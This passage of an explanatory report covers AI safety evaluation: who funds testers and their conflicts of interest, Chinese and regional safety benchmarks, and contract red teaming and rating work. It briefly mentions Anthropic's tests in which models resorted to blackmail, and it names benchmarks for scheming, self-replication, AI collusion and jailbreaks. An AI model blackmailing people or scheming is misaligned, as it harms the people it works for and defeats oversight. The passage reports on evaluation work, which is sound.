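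These funds have fewer donors behind them than the table suggests. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons. Some money may appear twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes its own grants.

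Coefficient's totals cover much more than evaluation, and some of the money may not be for AI. The 2025 figure combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. The $1 billion for 2026 is also allocated to catastrophic risks. It differs from the "over $1 billion" in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which covers all its causes in 2025, including global health.

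Coefficient's public database leaves out some large AI grants. By November it listed about $287 million from the two funds for 2026. Three grants that Manifund found elsewhere, including $160 million to an organization called Resolution, bring the total to about $527 million. Outsiders could trace roughly half of the expected billion with two months left in the year.

The other estimates are even less certain. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* included an estimate that Longview would direct $350 million in 2026, but the November version lowered this to $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, so outsiders could not check how much of its $250 million will go to testers.

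AI companies have given little through the one fund they set up together for outside safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropies, and it had just over $10 million. CrowdStrike is reportedly paying about nine times that for Dreadnode. The fund now appears to be winding down.

### How much goes to evaluation

The best-known figure for evaluation's share of this money comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post from October 2024. It found that 68 percent of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants that year, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The author spent a few hours on the analysis, classified most grants by their names alone, and warned that there were errors.

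The share was unusually high because most of those evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals to build benchmarks for AI agents. The figures for the year were also incomplete. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* put its technical safety spending for 2024 at about $50 million. The evaluation share for the full year would be 38 percent if none of the additional $22 million went to evaluation, and 82 percent if all of it did.

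A funder's priorities can influence government testing. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* reports that the British and American institutes used two benchmarks from this funding, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. The same document invited a second round of proposals, this time only for tests related to global catastrophes, and that round closed in April 2025.

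There seems to be no newer breakdown of Coefficient's grants. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, but the old 68 percent figure shouldn't be applied to that total, because the total includes training programs and other work that the forum post counted differently or not at all.

Founders Pledge made five AI grants in the first half of 2026, worth about $1.16 million. Three of them, worth $763,000, or 66 percent of the money, were for evaluation. In 2025 the AI Safety Fund divided more than $5 million among 11 projects. Seven of the project titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describe testing or measuring AI systems. Both of these smaller funders favor evaluation, but their combined grants come to less than 2 percent of Coefficient's 2025 total.

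### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, publishes enough detail about its funding to show what dependence on one funder looks like. It mainly measures what models can do, for example with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so its work is related to safety testing but not typical of it.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. Nine grants from Coefficient total $47,845,707, and all other donations with a stated amount total $2,211,000, which makes Coefficient's share 95.6 percent. One grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 is nearly half of Coefficient's total, but without it the share would still be 92 percent.

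Coefficient's share is calculated from itemized donations, not from Epoch's total income. The list omits the amounts of a grant from Schmidt Sciences and of contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and others. These payments would have to total about $45.6 million to reduce Coefficient's share to half. That seems unlikely for a handful of consulting and testing projects, though only Epoch can rule it out.

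The OpenAI contract shows why the missing amounts matter. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath and had access to the benchmark. OpenAI also ran the test itself before announcing that its o3 model had scored 25 percent, far above the previous best of under 2 percent. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but readers needed to know about the relationship to judge it.

Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes, discloses industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidizing its clients. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks because it expects its work to matter most if AI does well. These holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, but they give Epoch a small financial interest in the AI progress it reports on.

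### The dispute over independence

Critics worry about the donors as well as the companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, focuses on Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The article argues that medicine has disclosure rules and review boards for such conflicts of interest, but AI safety does not.

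That complaint goes too far, since METR, Apollo and Epoch all publish conflict-of-interest rules. But the rules are voluntary, and each organization enforces its own. The complaint also fits some testers better than others. Coefficient dominates Epoch's donations and is a principal supporter of FAR.AI, but it is not on METR's public donor list.

To reduce its financial conflicts of interest, Coefficient said in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) would by default keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient's work on AI policy does not affect its own wealth. This safeguard covers the two organizations' investments, but not everything their donors may own personally.

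The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. A tester that accepted its money and then published a damaging report on an OpenAI model could reduce the value of its funder's assets. Astralis, by contrast, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

Employees' money may soon matter more than company grants. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. It raises the question of what happens if an AI company's staff become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee that company. Anthropic has since gone public, which makes such gifts easier.

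METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. This rule is stricter than most, but harder to apply to the pooled funds that also support METR, unless those funds screen their own donors.

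Testers disagree about whether AI companies should pay for evaluations. METR refuses payment. Apollo Research normally charges a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that a healthy evaluation industry should pay its evaluators fairly, as older industries do. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the result, and it removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the AI company.

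Apollo also refuses separate grants from companies it evaluates, but it received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and some philanthropies helped finance. Because the fund pools money from both, the grant may comply with Apollo's rule, but pooling can also make it less clear whether an evaluator has accepted company money.

METR refuses payment from the companies but still depends on them, as Barnes acknowledged. They give it free use of their models for research and evaluations, in amounts METR describes as significant. If a company withdrew this access, which it could do at any time, METR could raise more money to pay for the company's public models but could not buy access to unreleased ones.

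Companies that give METR access also get some control over what it publishes. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. Without that condition, they might not have shared the evidence at all, but readers can't tell what they kept out of the public version.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer associated with the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that evaluation organizations are not independent, despite claiming to be. It also argues that testing shifts the burden of proof away from AI companies, since outsiders end up having to show that a model is dangerous. The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if every tester's funding were free of conflicts of interest. The writer weakens the first by preferring to cite Anthropic's results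 on blackmail, which came from the company testing its own models.

Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the final version of a model misses problems that arise earlier in development, and that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators would see far more than METR could in ten business days. But they would also spend months among the people whose work they were judging, and a company could end the arrangement if it disliked the results.

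Money from a wider range of donors would help with some of these problems, but companies would still control access to their models. A tester working for the EU AI Office may be in a better position, because the Office can demand access to a model even when the company would prefer not to share it.

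## Benchmarks from China and from regional research communities

Even a tester with full access to a model will find only the problems that the test questions can reveal, and most published questions are in English. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 open safety datasets they reviewed, or 78 percent, used only English. In Solanke's 2026 catalogue, 165 of 195 did, or 85 percent. The two reviews differ too much in method to show whether the share of English-only datasets is growing.

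Besides the ten datasets only in Chinese, Röttger and colleagues found one each in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French, and 16 that combined English with at least one other language. The dataset with the most languages covers 106, but its test cases are machine translations from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

### Why translation is not enough

Suppose a safety test includes the request "Write a funny post mocking the king's haircut." An author in London would probably consider this harmless and include it to check whether the model refuses too much. Even with a perfect Thai translation, the item would be wrong for Thailand, where insulting the king carries three to fifteen years in prison. A model that wrote the joke without a warning would pass the test and might get the user arrested.

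An author in Bangkok could write a better item, with a scoring rule that rewards a warning about the law. She would also know the nicknames and coded phrases that Thais use online to discuss the monarchy, which no English original would contain. But she would have to decide whether a model that refuses outright is protecting the user or helping the state silence its critics. Thais disagree about that, so local knowledge would not settle how to score a refusal.

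Tests of general knowledge have a similar problem, which is easier to measure. Earlier research cited in *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that about 28 percent of the questions in Global MMLU, a multilingual exam-style test, need culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9 percent of its geographic questions concern North America or Europe. Translating these questions into other languages does not change which regions they cover.

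Counting the countries that a test mentions can also mislead. Zahra and colleagues examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, and found 128 about Colombia and only 234 about the rest of the Global South. Colombia therefore accounted for more than a third of the Global South's total, but 117 of its questions ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and the researchers traced these to a single contributor.

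Zahra and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that every SimpleQA question requires checking in English. They gave every question the middle score on that point, which they define to mean that sources in other languages exist. For example, someone could presumably check a Colombian founding date in Spanish.

### China's testing bodies

Chinese is the best-covered language after English in the review by Röttger and colleagues. The Chinese state is closely involved in testing, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, handles much of the official work. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review of open sources by an American think tank, describes CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, which checks models for gender bias, violent content and breaches of "public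 order and morality."

One of Fangsheng's benchmarks apparently also tests for "appeals for rights" by the AI. In the newsletter ChinAI, political scientist Jeff Ding's *Abandoned?* lists what seems to be the same category as "appeal for power." The Chinese words for rights and power sound identical, but a model that asks for rights raises a different concern from one that seeks power. Translation can make it unclear to English readers what a Chinese test measures, a problem Thai readers also have with English tests.

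CAICT helps lead an industry alliance, which makes it easier to get companies to take part in its evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicizes the results. The 2026 program covers coding models, AI smartphones, development platforms and automated security tools. This range makes more sense in Chinese, where *anquan* means both safety and security.

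In July 2025 CAICT published risk ratings for 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable." These ratings were unusually open, since CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. For example, it reported that harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent under attack, but did not name the model. A warning about an unnamed model is of little use to a hospital choosing between two models, though a developer may learn something from its own certificate.

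CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content risk, because a model can produce sensitive material while reasoning even if the final answer leaves it out.

Other Chinese groups focus on different risks. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institution, published SALAD-Bench, which covers toxic content, manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its OpenCompass platform also runs foreign tests such as TruthfulQA. University researchers produced an early framework in 2023 that sorted tests into eight safety scenarios and six kinds of attack, as summarized in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026).

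Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, runs a platform that tracks catastrophic risks. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform initially covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Concordia argues that companies' own assessments lack standardization and that occasional outside tests can't track changes over time. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

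| Body | Type | Main tests | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank within a ministry | Fangsheng, AI Safety Benchmark | Bias, violence, public morality, attacks on safeguards, coding |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed laboratory | SALAD-Bench, Flames | Toxic content, weapons, manipulation, values |
| Beijing-AISI | Research institute | ForesightSafety Bench | Everyday harms, autonomous agents, catastrophic risks |
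| SuperCLUE | Benchmarking group | SuperCLUE-Safety, DSPSafeBench | General safety, jailbreaks |
| Concordia AI | Independent organization | Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Hacking, biology, chemistry, loss of control |

China's official counterpart to the British and American institutes, CnAISDA, is a network of existing institutions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the government supports it mainly because China wants to take part in international discussions, while leaders at home prioritize innovation and growth. If that is right, CnAISDA may be more useful for representing China at international meetings than for commissioning tests that could embarrass a Chinese company.

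Standards influence what all these bodies test. TC260, a committee of China's national standards body, wrote a technical standard for checking what generative AI produces. According to IAPS, the required tests cover bias, privacy violations and political control over content. An early draft of the standard also mentioned biological weapons and deception by AI, but the first draft of a more authoritative national version left out such long-term risks.

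Those risks have since returned to the official agenda. In 2026 TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety group led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance," according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The group brings together people who write the standards, run the tests and police the internet. Zhou's deputies come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a security testing center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. That institute had already helped SuperCLUE build DSPSafeBench, which includes jailbreak tests.

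### One large Chinese benchmark

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) has built one of the broadest Chinese tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides safety into 20 areas and 94 narrower risks. Seven areas are fundamental, such as privacy, hate and self-harm. Five are newer, including robots, scientific research and catastrophic risks such as self-replication. The other eight cover particular fields, such as medicine, law and finance.

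The researchers tested 22 models from American and Chinese companies, first with ordinary requests and then with five kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude models ranked safest overall, followed by the DeepSeek and GPT families. Meta's Llama models looked safe on ordinary requests, but jailbreaks raised their failure rates at least several-fold. The institute is linked to the Chinese state and gave its best marks to an American company, which is evidence that a national test need not favor the country's own industry.

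Nearly all the models did well on fundamental and field-specific risks. They did worse on autonomous agents, scientific research, robots, social manipulation and catastrophic risks. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have spent years training models to avoid the older harms and have had less practice with the newer ones. That is plausible, but each area has its own questions and scoring, so the newer tests may be harder. If a model failed 40 percent of the tests on self-replication and 5 percent of those on hate speech, that would not show that it is eight times as dangerous in the first area.

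Researchers compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with a version tuned for long reasoning and found the tuned version more vulnerable on several measures. They interpreted this as support for a trade-off between reasoning and safety. One pair of models can't establish that trade-off, because DeepSeek may have done less safety training on the tuned version.

Apart from its coverage of robots, the list of risks is similar to those used by evaluators in London or San Francisco. Shanghai AI Lab's technical report on frontier models, which Tong and colleagues describe, covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, scheming, runaway AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Chinese researchers evidently share many of their Western colleagues' fears. The clearest difference is that China's official standards treat political content as a safety matter.

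### What happened to three Chinese tests

A long list of tests is a poor guide to how many are still in use. In mid-2025 ChinAI checked three prominent Chinese benchmarks, and a follow-up in 2026 corrected part of the result.

SuperCLUE published its safety benchmark in September 2023 and last added models to it in January 2024. The group was still updating its other benchmarks at least weekly, so it seems to have lost interest in this one. Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University released Flames, a Chinese-language test of values, in November 2023. They last updated its page that December, and its leaderboard still showed the original results a year and a half later.

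CAICT did much better, publishing new results every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024, it tested seven language models and nine that also handle other media, such as images. Ding thought the scope had shrunk, because the first results of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. He withdrew that criticism in ChinAI's 2026 follow-up, after finding the detailed tests of coding models.

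Money and authority probably explain much of CAICT's better record. CAICT belongs to a ministry and is backed by an industry alliance, while Flames depended on a research team that could move on to the next paper. Ding also points out that companies can run a public benchmark themselves, so a web page with little activity doesn't prove that nobody uses the test. Neglected benchmarks are common outside China too, as Solanke's catalogue shows.

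### Five tests written elsewhere

Researchers in other regions have less money than CAICT, but several have recently built substantial tests of their own. They get local knowledge into the questions in quite different ways.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built *SEA-SafeguardBench* for Southeast Asia with researchers from AI Singapore, a government-funded national program. People checked its 21,640 samples in eight languages rather than relying on machine translation alone. The benchmark tests both chatbots and their safety filters. Even leading systems did worse on Southeast Asian material than on English texts. A company that tuned its filter on English data could therefore believe its product was safe in Jakarta without good evidence.

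Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, a public university, adapted the American bias test BBQ for India. A BBQ question describes two people and asks which of them did something bad, although the text doesn't say. A model that picks one anyway may be relying on a stereotype. *BharatBBQ* has 49,108 examples covering 13 social categories. The team translated them to make versions in eight languages, for a total of 392,864 examples. Models often showed more bias in Indian languages than in English.

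Even this test depends on translation between languages spoken in India. A stereotype about a caste or region may be familiar to Hindi speakers but mean little to Assamese speakers. The eight versions make it easy to compare languages, but they can't include prejudices found only among speakers of one language.

*AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025), a project from the Dakar design research company YUX, draws on African communities instead of an existing test. The team collected 1,163 stereotypes from communities in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, then used a language model, with human checks, to expand these into more than 5,000 pairs, each containing a stereotype and its opposite. A model with no preference would choose the stereotype half the time. Nine of the 11 models tested leaned significantly toward the stereotypes, choosing them between 63 and 78 percent of the time. The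 original stereotypes are local, but a model that may have biases of its own helped produce most of the final wording.

In Latin America, Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) created the *HESEIA* dataset through a training course that involved 370 high-school teachers and 5,370 students from 189 schools. The team includes researchers at Argentina's National University of Córdoba and the digital rights group Fundación Vía Libre. The teachers and students produced 46,499 sentences about stereotypes connected with their school subjects and communities, often in pairs that differ only in the group they mention. *HESEIA* contains more stereotypes that current models fail to recognize than earlier datasets do. This is a strong argument for asking people outside computer science, who know prejudices that a research team might never think to test.

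The *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 5,799 questions adapted to the Arab world, including direct attacks, indirect attacks and harmless requests that contain sensitive words. Most of the researchers were at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which Abu Dhabi's government set up and funds. They scored answers to controversial questions twice, once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's. The five models they tested differed greatly in safety.

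Scoring twice, once from the government's perspective and once from the opposition's, is a good idea because it lets readers see which political judgment produced each score. A model that refuses to criticize a ruler may look safe to one side and obstructive to the other. Politics can still affect the scores, since someone has to decide what each side thinks.

Three of these five projects test for stereotypes. Five examples are too few to show what regional researchers usually study, but stereotypes are a natural subject for them. Unlike the danger of a working recipe for nerve gas, stereotypes vary from place to place. A prejudice about fishermen in one province, for example, may be unknown in the next country.

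### Rating 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to compare national testing abilities. The November assessment used public information to judge how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI: 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries, and Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether anyone there had published a safety dataset. They used the answers to rate the country on 22 indicators, using the tiers S (the highest), A, B, C and D. The tiers depend on certain combinations of facts, not on the number of "yes" answers. The researchers sensibly did not combine the tiers into a national score or ranking, since having a good law does not make up for lacking a laboratory.

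Under the indicator for benchmarks, a country reaches tier A if a university there has published a safety benchmark and a dataset, a foreign company has used both to test a model, and there is a public record of updates. It reaches S if it also joins an international joint evaluation or if a public body runs a testing platform. Without a record of updates, it falls to B. The indicator sets no minimum frequency for updates, so a test like Flames, whose page changed only shortly after its release, might still count as maintained.

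Technical safety and evaluation was one of the weaker areas in the assessment. Nearly half of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for safety research and risk modeling, but fewer than 40 percent did so for red teaming and testing whole systems, and only about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy AI. About two-thirds reached those tiers for setting standards. A country can adopt an international standard fairly cheaply, but red teaming needs specialists, tools and steady funding.

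The method favors countries that publish a lot. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, mainly official documents and websites. The method would count a modest test on GitHub but miss a defense ministry's secret tests. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that countries disclose different amounts and that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that an arrangement doesn't exist.

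The choice of countries also leaves out some of the best regional work. The 24 don't include Argentina, or Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, where the AfriStereo team collected its stereotypes. Kenya belongs to the international network of government testers, so its absence from the list doesn't show that it hasn't begun to prepare.

Chinese institutions led the assessment. The World Internet Conference is Chinese-founded, and AI Safety in China describes it as close to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. One of the three co-leads works at the University of Cambridge, and some contributors are from British and French organizations, but every institution in the writing group is either Chinese or the conference itself. Zeng Yi, another co-lead, is a senior author of ForesightSafety Bench, which the assessment cites and which could count toward China's rating for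 benchmarks.

The ratings may still be accurate. Outsiders can check them against the published rules, and the decision not to rank countries limits what anyone could gain by biasing them. But readers would have more reason to trust the Chinese results if researchers with no stake in Chinese benchmarks had assigned the ratings, just as outsiders are better judges of an American company's model than the company itself.

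### The argument over evaluation sovereignty

Some writers want every country to be able to design and check its own tests. Deshmukh (2026) calls this "evaluation sovereignty" in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, an essay for India's Observer Research Foundation. Domestic institutions could then write, audit and validate benchmarks that fit local languages, laws, risks and development plans.

Deshmukh's best evidence is from India, where researchers have found caste and religious stereotypes that Western fairness tests capture poorly. An Indian regulator that relied on those tests could approve a chatbot that treats Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, with contempt. She also worries that tests carry their makers' priorities abroad, so a country in Africa or Latin America that replaced American benchmarks with Chinese ones would still be using tests that reflect another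 country's priorities.

Deshmukh is less convincing about access. American companies keep the weights and training data of their best models private, so foreign regulators often have to rely on what the companies disclose. Deshmukh presents this as another reason for sovereignty, but a government with an excellent test in Hindi would still need a law like the European Union's, or the company's goodwill, to run it on an unreleased model.

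Separate national tests also make results harder to compare. The World Internet Conference warns that the same model may yield different conclusions under different risk categories, benchmarks and red-team tasks. This problem already exists without national rivalry. Solanke found that a "safety score" can mean strict confidentiality in one benchmark and a weighted measure of medical safety in another. Deshmukh herself cites a finding that 63 percent of the benchmarks companies highlight are each used by only one developer. Two hundred national versions could make this worse, and small countries would have to maintain tests that few people abroad used.

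Censorship is a more serious objection. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Human Rights in China, describes a study that found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A government that controls the definition of safety can require models to hide its crimes and then certify those models as safe. Calling the test sovereign would make it harder for foreigners to object.

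Suppose two countries use the same 100 questions, of which 80 concern weapons, self-harm and similar dangers and 20 ask for criticism of the government. A model handles 76 of the 80 dangerous requests properly and answers all 20 political ones. The first country counts political answers as failures and gives the model 76 percent. The second counts refusals to answer them as failures and gives it 96 percent. A second model that refuses every political question would get the opposite scores, so each country would choose a different model as the safer one, even if both handled the dangerous requests equally well.

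This matters for mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results. Zhou has called for TC260's new group to explore it, and the World Internet Conference suggests working toward it gradually. Recognition could spare companies from repeating expensive tests and help countries that have few testers. But if countries recognized only a total score, a Swedish regulator might accept a certificate that a model earned partly by refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square.

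Censorship is a good reason to reject some national tests, but it doesn't justify relying on foreign ones. A government can censor chatbots by law, whether or not it has a benchmark. The teachers in Latin America and the communities in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria supplied knowledge that no foreign laboratory had, and neither project needed a government to define safety for it. Sovereignty in Deshmukh's sense would be safer if universities and civil society groups could also write tests, instead of one official body writing them all.

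Countries could also share part of a test and write the rest themselves. A common section on weapons, hacking and self-harm would keep models comparable, which joint exercises have begun to do, including the nine-language one that Singapore helped lead. Local sections would cover slang, law and prejudice, and their questions and scoring rules would be open to foreign critics unless publishing them would help an attacker. If countries reported the sections separately, a regulator in Stockholm could accept China's results on hacking and ignore its results on political speech.

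## Contract red teamers and annotators

AI companies often get local knowledge, and much of their other testing labor, from contract workers. A company hires a vendor, which recruits people to write attacks or rate answers, sometimes without telling them who the client is. Reporters and researchers traced several of these arrangements in 2025 and 2026, mostly with help from workers who asked for anonymity.

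### Meta's order to Covalen

In one well-documented case, Meta hired Covalen, an outsourcing firm in Dublin, to test rival chatbots. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarizes WIRED's investigation of the project. Hundreds of contractors created accounts for invented teenagers and used them to test OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. In one round, which ended in August 2025, they sent more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still active in April 2026.

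Many of the prompts were written as if by children in trouble. In one, a pregnant 13-year-old asked where to buy pills, and in another a girl wanted to hide an eating disorder from her parents. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds concerned suicide and self-harm, hundreds more concerned eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. The contractors also sent pictures, some of pills and knives, and logged the chatbots' replies in spreadsheets. An internal Covalen document described the results as "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance."

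Putting the same desperate questions to three chatbots is a useful safety test. But OpenAI, Google and Character.AI did not know about the testing, so a dangerous reply logged in Dublin would not have reached the company that could fix it. All three companies ban such testing in their terms of service. Meta called the testing responsible, industry-standard practice and said it does not train its models on competitor benchmarking. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence disagreed, saying that a long project using fake children's accounts went beyond normal evaluation and that safety could become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices."

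These two readings can both be true, though The Next Web thinks they can't. Meta could learn from the same spreadsheet how to protect teenagers and where its rivals are weak.

Covalen's workers also wrote material for Meta's models. A woman who did this for 14 months told the Irish Examiner that she wrote both prompts and responses on subjects that included suicide and child exploitation. In *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*, she recalls having to "think like a predator."

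### How vendors choose and check workers

Mercor, an American company that sells training data to AI developers, recruits more selectively. 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them," 2026) follows a writer it calls Katya, a pseudonym. Another company's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to a Mercor page that asked for a video interview with an AI called Melvin. She found this suspicious and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still out of work, she got a message inviting her to apply to Mercor and did the interview, in which Melvin asked about her résumé. Some weeks after that, Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software.

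Katya joined several hundred people writing questions that a chatbot user might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. Managers referred only to "the client," and nobody told Katya what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started and never resumed.

Katya, a former journalist and content marketer, had 45 minutes between signing her next contract with Mercor and attending a training call on a Sunday evening. This time she rated real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practicing English.

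OpenAI uses contract raters on a larger scale. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and criticize the replies. Among other things, they check whether ChatGPT flatters users too much or presents itself as human. Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors.

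Other contractors review the raters' work, partly to catch anyone who has used AI to do it. Under their instructions, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of a person's work and may not use AI detection tools, because these are unreliable. They also may not tell raters what made them suspicious, since this would help cheaters avoid detection. Withholding the reason presumably also makes it hard for an honest rater to answer the accusation. Mercor says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

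Random answers are harder to catch than copied text. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst response on purpose, or chose at random without paying attention. The contractor doubted this made much difference among hundreds of raters, but the effect depends on how many people rate each item. If only three do and the two careful raters disagree, the third rater's random or deliberately bad choice decides the result.

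### Safety work and general labeling

Only two parts of this work, red teaming and safety rating (judging whether answers are harmful), are safety evaluation. General labelers do everything else, from marking objects in photographs to grading prose. The same vendor often sells red teaming, safety rating and general labeling, and one person may do all three.

Job titles are little help in telling contract red teamers and annotators apart. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report on Google's raters at GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi. One of them, Sawyer, had worked as a "generalist rater" since March 2024. At first she moderated distressing text and images only occasionally, but it later became her only work, although neither her title nor her job description had mentioned moderation.

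Workers may not know what their work is for. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports that moderators spent years viewing the worst material on social media without anyone telling them that they were being used to train AI.

General labeling can be as grim as safety work. In an AFP report that Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP*, Kenyan labeler Ephantus Kanyugi describes zooming in on the wounds of dead people to outline them for an AI system. His account is evidence about how vendors treat labelers, but not about red teaming.

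| Workers | What they did | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Covalen contractors posing as teenagers | Tried to get harmful answers from rival chatbots | Red teaming |
| OpenAI contractors on Project Lily | Criticized replies, including for flattery | Partly safety rating |
| Katya on her second Mercor project | Rated tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions | General rating |
| Sawyer at GlobalLogic | Rated Google's AI products, then only distressing content | Changed over time |
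| Kanyugi in Kenya | Outlined wounds in photographs | General labeling |
| Covalen's annotators as a whole | Wrote prompts and answers, and assessed online content | Records do not separate the tasks |

Some labeling also happens inside AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that Meta drafted elite engineers to label data, which infuriated them. A count of vendors' staff would miss such labelers and include many people who never test for safety.

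### Pay, layoffs and organizing

A union organizer told The Journal, an Irish news site, that AI workers at outsourcing firms earn about €32,000 a year on average, or about €16 an hour for a 39-hour week. The advertisement Katya saw offered a far higher rate, but she had no guarantee of work beyond her current task. At $45 an hour, her first project would have paid $720 for two eight-hour days.

Other platforms also advertise work without promising any. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job postings from one platform, Mindrift, in about four months, or roughly 46 a day. Mindrift calls the work gigs, not jobs. The Pulitzer Center argues that such companies use their pool of registered workers to win contracts from big technology companies.

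*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes low wages and unpaid training in the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* (2025) accuses Scale AI, a large data vendor, of wage theft. Both cover data work in general, so they can't show whether red teamers earn more or less than other labelers.

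The layoffs at Covalen, which began consulting staff about job cuts in November 2025, are better documented. Eurofound, an EU agency, puts the redundancies in that round at 300. *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026), published by the Communications Workers' Union (CWU), says the affected staff were offered only the legal minimum in redundancy pay. The CWU went on strike in January 2026 for better terms and union recognition.

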